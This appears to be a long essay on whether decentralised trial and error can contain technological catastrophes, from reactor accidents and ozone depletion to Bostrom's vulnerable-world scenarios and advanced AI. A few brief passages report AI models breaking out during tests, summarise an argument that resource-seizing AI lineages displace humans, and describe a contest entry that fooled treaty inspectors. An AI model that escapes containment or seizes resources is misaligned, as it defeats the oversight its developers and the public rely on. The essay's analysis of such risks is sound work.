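The largest reactor running in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but by 1966 utilities were ordering reactors six times as powerful. If the core of such a reactor melted, it might break through the containment, so the Atomic Energy Commission began to rely mainly on preventing a meltdown. This made the regulators' job much harder, because instead of checking that the containment building could withstand the worst credible accident, they had to imagine every way an accident could begin, and someone could always think of another. Partly as a result, the labour needed to build each kilowatt of capacity rose from about 3.5 hours for reactors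 due in the early 1970s to a projected 13 to 18 hours by the mid-1980s.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 happened in a way that nobody had foreseen. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. The instruments showed it as closed, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before they realised their mistake, and part of the core apparently melted. The containment building trapped most of the radioactive material, and people within fifty miles received on average less than 1 per cent of a normal year's background radiation.

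A similar problem had already occurred at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but the warning was lost among the thousands of reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received each year. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute to analyse such reports and share them. The industry could learn from the accident with the loss of only one reactor because the older strategy, containment, had worked when prevention failed.

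But experience can't establish that reactors are safe enough. In 1982 the commission proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. For a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, this means a fatal accident no more than once in 10,000 years. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a hundred reactors would have to run for about 300 years without a fatal accident. Regulators therefore have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, and their calculation will omit any sequence of failures that nobody has thought of. The same problem arises with any technology that must almost never fail.

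### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a gloomier lesson from Three Mile Island. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that some systems are bound to have major accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee (interactive complexity) and trouble spreads faster than people can stop it (tight coupling). Better training and extra safety devices can't remove the danger. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) concluded that some systems "are just too dangerous to exist".

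Perrow's examples don't fit the theory neatly. The 2011 article presents Fukushima as the kind of unpredictable cascade that such systems produce. But in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he writes that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl was a normal accident, because a normal accident happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. If people could have prevented the two worst reactor accidents, those accidents support stricter regulation at least as much as abolition. Perrow's best reply is that carelessness is normal too, so a technology that is safe only when careful people run it will eventually be run by careless people.

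Reactor accidents have also killed far fewer people than many expected. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts the expected deaths from radiation at zero for Three Mile Island and close to zero for Fukushima. It attributes about fifty deaths to the Fukushima evacuation, though the local government has since linked more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and radiation from it may eventually cause some 4,000 fatal cancers. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010.

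Perrow counted a technology as potentially catastrophic if it could kill hundreds of people at once, according to *Book Review*. Chernobyl shows that nuclear power belongs in that category, but the accident was hundreds of thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Serious accidents have kept happening, as Perrow predicted, and the industry has survived to learn from each one. Regulators deserve only part of the credit for this, because a reactor fire can't spread from country to country as a disease can.

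### The hole that nobody predicted

Damage to the upper atmosphere could not be physically contained. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would split them there and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. More of this light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

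Waiting for proof would have been dangerous because CFCs can take ten years to reach the stratosphere and up to a century to break down. Ozone levels also vary so much naturally that scientists doubted they could confirm a loss until it reached about 5 per cent. So they tested parts of the theory separately. Balloon measurements showed CFCs in the stratosphere, in amounts that decreased with height as the theory predicted. In the laboratory, light from ultraviolet lamps broke chlorine atoms off the molecules.

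In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most spray cans but not in refrigerators. Morone and Woodhouse admired this as a cheap way to reduce the danger while research continued. The American Chemical Society had complained that the rules would rest entirely on "an unverified scientific prediction". That was largely true, but acting on the prediction was right in this case.

After that, progress stalled. Canada, Sweden, Norway and Denmark also banned the sprays, but most of Europe did not. An American proposal to limit total production drew about 2,000 formal complaints and failed. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1983, which made further action look unnecessary. New research then brought the estimates back to around 15 per cent. Meanwhile, the world was releasing as much of these chemicals as it had at the height of the controversy.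 Morone and Woodhouse wrote that international cooperation was necessary but "improbable".

In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone layer over their station had become about a third thinner than in earlier decades. No model had predicted this, because the models left out chemical reactions that take place on cloud particles in extreme cold. An American satellite had recorded the low readings, but the software had flagged them as suspect. Scientists had tested the theory piece by piece and confirmed that CFCs were dangerous, but they had not discovered the worst of the danger. It was partly luck that the hole opened over a nearly empty continent, so that it could alarm people before many were harmed.

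### Trial and error inside a treaty

*Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, a January 1987 review of *Averting Catastrophe* in the Christian Science Monitor, asked how nations would work together to control a hazard that crossed borders. That September, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. American CFC manufacturers, who expected tighter rules at home, had come to prefer international limits that would also bind their foreign rivals.

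The Montreal Protocol was binding, but the negotiators designed it to be tightened in small steps. Scientists regularly assess the state of the ozone layer, and members can then vote to speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list. Such a vote binds every member without new ratification. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

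Lindblom's method thus worked inside a strong treaty, but the ozone case does not suggest that the world can do without one. In the thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, voluntary national bans reduced global releases only briefly. In 2009 a NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065.

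Independent monitoring helped too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards. Even with good compliance, a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone over Antarctica would not recover until about 2066, almost eighty years after the treaty.

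A defender of informal order can fairly call ozone an easy case for a treaty, because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes. Fossil fuels are much harder to give up, and Morone and Woodhouse doubted that governments would act on global warming in the foreseeable future. They were largely right. The main climate agreement lets each country choose its own target, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than two-thirds higher than when they wrote.

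### Bouncing back or looking ahead

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had encouraged Morone and Woodhouse when their project was in trouble. He thought governments spent too much effort on preventing harm. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Early models of any machine are unreliable, and they get safer because people use them and fix the faults, so fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from.

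Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, the attempt to prevent harm, from resilience, the capacity to recover from it. Anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and which remedy won't make things worse. Resilience relies on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations, which help with whatever happens. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, cites an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces the risks facing a 45-year-old factory worker by about as much as removing every workplace hazard. Spending money to guard against imaginary dangers can therefore lead to deaths.

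This argument is strong for hazards that leave most of a society's resources intact. It is much weaker for a disaster that halves the world's output, because the survivors would have lost the resources that resilience depends on. Wildavsky recognized this exception. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if people believe the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, they need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the energy supply.

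Later defenders of trial and error allow similar exceptions. Thierer (2020), in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, argues that society typically adapts and "muddles through", but he includes irreversible and catastrophic harm among the grounds for slowing a technology down. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to slow it. The main disagreement is about who must prove what, and how soon. If critics have to show that a catastrophe is highly probable before anyone acts, the exception will rarely apply in time.

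*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) explains why proof of harm tends to arrive late, a problem Collingridge called the dilemma of control. When a technology is young, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it has become expensive. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) points out that scholars cite the dilemma more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes a remedy. He argued that because forecasts will often be wrong, people should favour decisions that are easy to reverse, and be wary of technologies that are large, slow to build and hard to replace. The rush in the 1960s to order reactors six times bigger than any in operation was the opposite of this advice.

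The dilemma is often milder in practice. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant. Rules for such harms lag behind but eventually catch up, which is good enough as long as nature doesn't collapse suddenly in the meantime. The article predicts more trouble where the cause of harm is itself new, where the risk depends on how people react to the technology, or where the technology is a broad and poorly defined set of abilities. Advanced AI fits all of these descriptions fairly well.

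### Does AI spread slowly enough to learn from?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the best current case that societies will have time to learn as AI spreads. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. After a method is invented, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because of regulation and because a tool that does well in tests may fail in a hospital.

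Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience. They would rather strengthen defences across society than restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, which could create single points of failure.

Their case depends on how fast AI spreads compared with how fast people can correct mistakes. Suppose it takes three years to notice a serious fault and fix it. If use of the technology doubles every ten years, use will have grown by about a quarter by the time the fix arrives. It will have grown eightfold if it doubles every year and 64-fold if it doubles every six months.

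Some evidence from 2026 fits the slow picture well. In October Utah began a trial in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions, from a short list of skin treatments, without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. This is very close to what Morone and Woodhouse recommend, which is to limit the possible damage, start cautiously and relax the rules with experience. Decrypt reported the same month that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code.

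Adoption has been much faster inside Anthropic. The company estimated in September that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The share doubled every five or six weeks, a pace that must soon slow. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. AI companies have few of the obstacles that hold back a hospital. Faster adoption also matters most at AI companies, because it could speed up AI development itself.

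Criminals don't wait for regulators either. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the attacks probably involved AI. In November, according to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, but said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite that finding in support of strengthening defences, though many organisations will take years to do what the centre recommends.

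The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are harder to reconcile with that argument because they happened during tests. Slow adoption by customers can't protect anyone from a model that escapes before its release. The incidents also expose a weakness in the advice to test first, which works only if the test is safe. As at Three Mile Island, the damage was small enough for the companies to learn from it, but a more capable model might do too much damage for that.

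Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible is easiest to follow when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so no one can reliably withdraw the model. The best models with published weights are some months behind the leading closed ones. Companies and governments therefore have only those months to learn what a new closed model can do and prepare for it before a similar model's weights are published.

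## Which technologies would informal order fail to contain?

A few months of warning help only if people can act in that time, and some technologies might do their damage before anyone could respond. Bostrom sorts the dangers into four types by who causes the harm and why. Each type challenges informal order in a different way.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Who causes the harm | What informal order would have to do |
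|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mass destruction (type 1) | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | A few people with very unusual motives | Stop people who don't fear punishment |
| Incentives to strike first (type 2a) | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out | Powerful actors with ordinary motives | Keep the threat of punishment alive after the attack |
| Many small harms (type 2b) | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Huge numbers of people with ordinary motives | Put pressure on nearly everybody at once |
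| Hidden fatal risk (type 0) | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | People who misjudge the danger | Make people check before the first trial |

### When one person is enough

If one person in a million cannot be deterred, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Most of them could never build a serious weapon, so the danger depends on how many have both the motive and the ability. If ability is unrelated to motive and one person in a million has it, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. That number rises to 0.8 if one person in 10,000 has the ability, and to eight if one in 1,000 does. The true overlap could be smaller, because laboratories vet their staff, or larger, because people who want to cause destruction may seek out the training.

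The number of capable actors matters even when nearly all of them are sensible. The table assumes that each actor has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others.

| Capable actors | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nine states have nuclear weapons. For a thousand actors to be as safe as nine, each would have to be about 110 times less likely to cause a disaster. Deterrence and reputation can't easily achieve that, because the remaining risk comes mostly from people who ignore both.

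Bostrom notes that a technology can be dangerous because it makes moderate harm extremely easy or because it makes extreme harm moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

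Scientists might fail to keep such a discovery secret, as Bostrom illustrates with a story about the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard also finds the easy way to make a bomb. He has little hope of persuading his colleagues to keep quiet unless he explains the danger, and explaining it would spread the knowledge. Other physicists would eventually make the discovery anyway.

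A would-be attacker's relative or supplier may still notice something odd and call the police, as often happens with ordinary terrorism. But such tips catch only some plots, and in a world with eight capable attackers, police would need to catch all of them.

### Is it getting easier for a few people to kill many?

Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he wrote that people often warn about guns, germs, planes and computer hacking, but that he had yet to see data showing a rising trend for any of them. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons could be in theory. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were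 about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is good evidence that technology has not steadily given loners more power. It is weaker evidence about pathogens, because they copy themselves, which makes the cost per death less informative. A single discovery can also end a flat trend. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) discusses the related argument that if a simple way to destroy the world existed, someone would have stumbled on it already. He replies that people develop dangerous weapons by understanding nature better and so learning where to look, and rarely by chance.

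Advanced AI could end the flat trend by giving loners the skills they lack, and researchers have begun to measure whether it does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks chosen to represent the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use the leading AI models and the internet completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

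With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. The people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times was plausible. This suggests that AI in mid-2025 helped novices somewhat but didn't give them the skills of a virologist.

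Later evidence is less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, so clumsiness at the bench looked like the main obstacle. But only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and by 2026 newer models no longer made several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect.

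AI already makes a large difference on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

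Experts disagree about how much the need for practical skill still protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency shares the general worry, though the models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested still struggled with a complete design task. MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. However, it also reports that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

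In cybersecurity, AI has clearly increased the number of attacks. The jump in Japanese breach reports in October 2026 comes close to the kind of data Hanson asked for, but it measures the number of incidents, not the damage one attacker can do. Britain's cyber agency also found that AI made attacks faster and cheaper but not new in kind. Hanson's claim therefore still holds for the damage small actors have done so far. It looks much less reliable as a forecast than it did in 2018, because lack of skill was one of the main limits on small actors.

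### Fewer attackers or better defences

Bostrom's main remedies are much stronger policing and global governance. The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two milder ones. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that Bostrom treats invention as a blind draw from an urn, when we could look inside. He wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that they can find the black balls early and avoid developing them. Such a map could be useful without covering every detail, just as a good car mechanic can work from a general picture of how the parts connect and which ones tend to break.

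A map like this would help governments decide which research to fund. It would also show attackers where to look, the same problem Szilard faced. Nielsen notes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-seeking people to found what became the leading AI companies.

Ćirković also proposes shrinking the "apocalyptic residual" itself. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce many of the people who would destroy civilisation, among both their followers and their victims. His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel can't establish how common such people are, but opposing totalitarianism is worthwhile anyway and needs no new surveillance.

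But each actor's residual risk would have to shrink a lot. With a thousand capable actors, halving each one's yearly chance of causing a disaster lowers the total yearly risk from 63 to 39 per cent. Cutting each one's chance to a tenth of its original level still leaves a total risk of 9.5 per cent.

Defensive technology could do more, since a vaccine or a secure computer network works just as well against someone who doesn't mind dying. If defences stopped 99 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk from the same thousand actors would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Bostrom therefore favours what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems that spot disease outbreaks early.

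Defence fits well with muddling through because a country can improve its own defences without waiting for a treaty. Funding them is harder. A bank, for example, has good reason to protect its own computers, but much less reason to pay for an early warning system that mostly benefits strangers. Nielsen points out that much of safety is a public good, so markets supply too little of it, and suggests that governments consider something like a tax on the dangers that AI companies create.

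There may also be no good defence against some weapons. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons. If so, the world would have been permanently vulnerable had nuclear bombs been easy to make. Even where a defence is possible, Bostrom's argument about timing still applies, because the defence has to be ready before the weapon spreads.

### When it pays to strike first

Leaders with ordinary motives could also destroy civilisation if technology rewarded whoever attacked first. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a wider area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time. Each side would then have had a strong reason to attack first.

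The temptation to strike first can come from fear alone. Suppose a country would lose 90 per cent of its people if its rival struck first, 20 per cent if it struck first itself, and nobody if neither attacked. Striking first reduces its expected losses if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20/90, or about 22 per cent. If the rival has a secure force that could kill 85 per cent in return, striking first reduces expected losses only if the chance of an attack is above 94 per cent. Both governments can make this calculation, and each has more reason to expect an attack because it knows the other may strike out of fear.

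Bostrom adds that conquest might also become profitable again if automated factories made land and raw materials much more valuable. Some scholars think that conquest has become less profitable in modern economies and that this has helped keep the peace.

The repeated game can show how likely a knockout blow has to be before deterrence fails. Let w be the chance that a violation leaves nobody able to punish it. The chance of punishment then falls from q to q(1 − w), so restraint holds only if

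**q(1 − w) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).**

With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, and with punishment otherwise certain (q = 1), restraint can survive a high chance of a knockout blow (w) when the temptation is small. At T = 5, it fails only when w is above about 0.89. At T = 15, it fails when w is above about 0.33.

This overstates what informal order can contain, because it counts only a single year's gain from cheating. A state that has disabled its rivals can go on collecting T every year. At T = 5, a state that cheats gains 2 at once. In later years it gains a further 18 if the knockout succeeds and loses 18 if it fails. Restraint therefore holds only if 2 + 18w ≤ 18(1 − w).

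| Temptation | Restraint fails above this w if the cheat gains for one year | Restraint fails above this w if the cheat gains for good |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| T = 15 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

At T = 15, a one-in-twenty chance of permanent victory is enough. A government that believed in a plan for superintelligence could see it as such a chance, which is why MAIM's supporters want to sabotage these projects before they succeed.

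Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes w to be, and leaders have often been too confident of a quick victory. But a country can lower w on its own, as both superpowers did with their submarines and mobile launchers. Where a technology allows that sort of protection, informal order can contain it fairly well.

### Small harms that add up

Civilisation can collapse without an attack if enough people each do something slightly harmful. Bostrom's example is a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the planet warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He also imagines cheaper fossil fuels, costlier clean energy, and a long period in which the gases build up without much visible effect before temperatures rise sharply.

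Suppose a thousand companies can each earn an extra $1 million by using a process that does $3 million of damage, spread evenly over all of them. A company that uses the process bears $3,000 of the damage it causes, so it gains $997,000. If every company uses it, each earns $1 million but bears $3 million of damage.

When nearly everyone pollutes, informal order would have to make almost everybody restrain almost everybody else. Two rivals can punish a breach of their agreement by breaking it in return, but a company that pollutes in retaliation also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Boycotts are hard to organise too, because nearly every potential boycotter is an offender. Delay weakens restraint further, since a decision-maker with an annual discount factor of d = 0.9 gives harm that arrives in 40 years only about 1.5 per cent of the weight of harm today.

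Slow harm leaves time to respond. People may invent a substitute, as chemical companies did for CFCs, and once the clean product is cheaper, nobody needs to enforce anything. Bostrom admits that to make warming a threat to civilisation, he probably has to assume that nobody can cool the planet artificially. If somebody could, the danger might instead come from the country that wants the most cooling, which is known as the free-driver problem.

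### How competition wears safeguards away

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* applies a similar argument to AI. It grants the optimists a great deal. The first superintelligent systems are fairly kind, people can learn from experiments on weaker ones, and good defences catch most attempts to seize power. The economy gives the Earth special protection. Even so, the post expects most biological humans to die or die out within about 10 to 80 years, because nobody has made the safeguards perfect. Its reasoning goes as follows:

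1. Digital minds are easy to copy and to modify.
2. At least a few lineages set out to take as many resources as they can. One is enough.
3. The unclaimed resources of the solar system eventually run out.
4. No coalition or authority is strong enough to hold everyone back.
5. Natural selection therefore favours the lineages that take the most, and systems that spend resources on being kind to humans fall behind.

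Even a very small leak could be enough for greedy systems to catch up with everyone else. Suppose they start with a millionth of all resources. They catch up in about 145 years if they grow 10 per cent a year faster than everyone else, and in about 20 if they double relative to everyone else every year. Safeguards that stop 99.9999 per cent of the problem at the start therefore also have to stop the remainder from growing.

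According to the post, superintelligent systems that see this coming could prevent it by agreement, but only if the ones that still care about something other than growth make the agreement while they are dominant. If digital minds run hundreds or thousands of times faster than ours, a one-year delay could allow many generations of selection.

Hanson instead objects that stopping all such competitors would take an absurd amount of power, held forever, and might prevent a lot of valuable change. The post agrees about the power, says this is why the problem is hard, and acknowledges a lot of uncertainty. Its weakest step is probably the assumption that the greedy systems keep growing faster. If the others can defend what they already own, being greedy stops being an advantage once nothing is left to claim.

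In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats the same worry more generally. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, although no one had decided that humanity should farm.

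Assadi names three conditions that could stop such drift:

- a world government that bans practices which give an advantage but which people don't want;
- coordination among many actors strong enough to do the same without a government;
- a defensive advantage so strong that a group can ignore its competitors and still survive.

Remote islands once gave some hunter-gatherers the third kind of protection. Farmers had no ships that could reach the Andaman Islands, so the islanders could keep their way of life.

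Someone who thinks drift is inevitable when all three conditions are missing can work out its minimum probability by multiplying the chance that the first is missing, the chance that the second is missing if the first is, and the chance that the third is missing if the first two are. If each chance is 50 per cent, the minimum is 12.5 per cent, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out first. If all three conditions are equally likely to hold, each would need a chance of more than 78 per cent to bring the minimum below 1 per cent. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures and only wants to show that ruling out an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence.

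Only the first condition requires a central authority, so a defender of muddling through can hope for the other two. Assadi gives some grounds for that hope. States could put money into escrow and lose it if they broke an agreement. Rivals might even build machines together to enforce their treaties if each could trust the other's engineering, which is doubtful. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked innocent but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program would accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

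There is also evidence against drift. Countries keep laws and customs that seem to make them poorer, such as stricter limits on nuclear power than on more dangerous fossil fuels. Assadi replies that technology may have been changing too fast for competition to eliminate such practices, and that selection could do so if progress slowed. He leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad, and warns that attempts to prevent one could create other risks.

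### Dangers that nobody sees

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, would explode with a force of about 6 megatons, and no more than 8. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion, but it did, and the force reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

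If a technology carried a hidden fatal risk of this sort, the threat of punishment would be useless. Nobody would think they were breaking a rule, and no one would be left to blame them after the disaster. Scientists' habit of checking one another's work might help, but it has limits. Suppose a safety analysis finds no danger, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in one in a hundred of those cases the experiment would kill everyone. The risk is then 1 in 100,000, which amounts to 82,000 expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion.

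A world authority might contain hidden dangers no better than informal order would. Bostrom counts a danger as hidden only if well-coordinated actors would also have gone ahead, believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. An authority would help only if it insisted on more checking than rivals in a hurry would. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1 per cent risk of igniting the atmosphere, they might have wanted ten more years of study, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't wait. Bostrom classes that case with the incentives to strike first, because the race would have led them to take the risk. A trusted agreement would have helped most in that case.

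Nobody knows whether any such danger exists. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that we are extremely unlikely ever to find a technology that makes our destruction nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He sees a range of positions between the two. He also describes an imaginary planet to show why a good record can mislead. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and grains of magnesium cover the ground. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and think the idea absurd, and their history gives them every reason to believe they live in a friendly world. Then somebody who understands chemistry makes a spark and some oxygen. The burning magnesium breaks down the carbon dioxide and releases more oxygen, so the fire spreads across the planet.

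### When the most hopeful person decides

More often, some people see a danger and others don't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some error. If the step is harmful, it will still be taken if just one member mistakenly judges it beneficial, which is more likely in a larger group.

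In the model, p is the chance that a person wrongly thinks a harmful step is good. With N people who judge independently, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the step's true value is −1 and people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then p is about 16 per cent, and the chance that somebody takes the step grows quickly:

| People able to act | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
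|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Australia's rabbits are a real example. Many people could have released rabbits there. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a couple of dozen for hunting, expecting little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Reputation is a weak restraint here because the person who acts is trying to do good, and someone who believes they are saving the world may put up with disgrace or prison. Bostrom and colleagues instead propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone hold back enough to cancel the bias. They can share what they know, or take a vote and abide by it. If they can't communicate, each can ask whether a majority of the others would agree. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though it wouldn't prevent that person's mistakes.

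People can also correct for the curse themselves. If I am the only one who wants to go ahead, my estimate is probably the most optimistic, so I should lower it. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally common, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero. If two people could act, each should go ahead only if the estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above about 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, because rational people allow for their own fallibility. That is true in the model, but the people most likely to act alone are presumably those who allow least for their fallibility.

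Formal bodies can have the reverse problem. When everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic member can block good steps. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council veto as an example, though vetoes often reflect national interests more than honest mistakes.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a serious objection to their own principle of conformity, which is that history might have gone worse if people had always followed it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Many scientists and reformers also acted against the opinion of nearly everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. *The Unilateralist’s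 “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up their concession about history and defends unilateral action.

Lindblom would have sympathised with the mavericks, since mutual adjustment needs people who try things that others dislike. But he also relied on being able to undo what they tried. People could still debate the Pentagon Papers after Ellsberg leaked them, whereas Australians never managed to get rid of the rabbits once they were released. Asking colleagues before taking a step that could be both irreversible and catastrophic is a habit that takes little effort and needs no world authority. It still binds only the people who accept it, so if 19 out of 20 laboratories agree to abide by a vote, the twentieth may take the step anyway.
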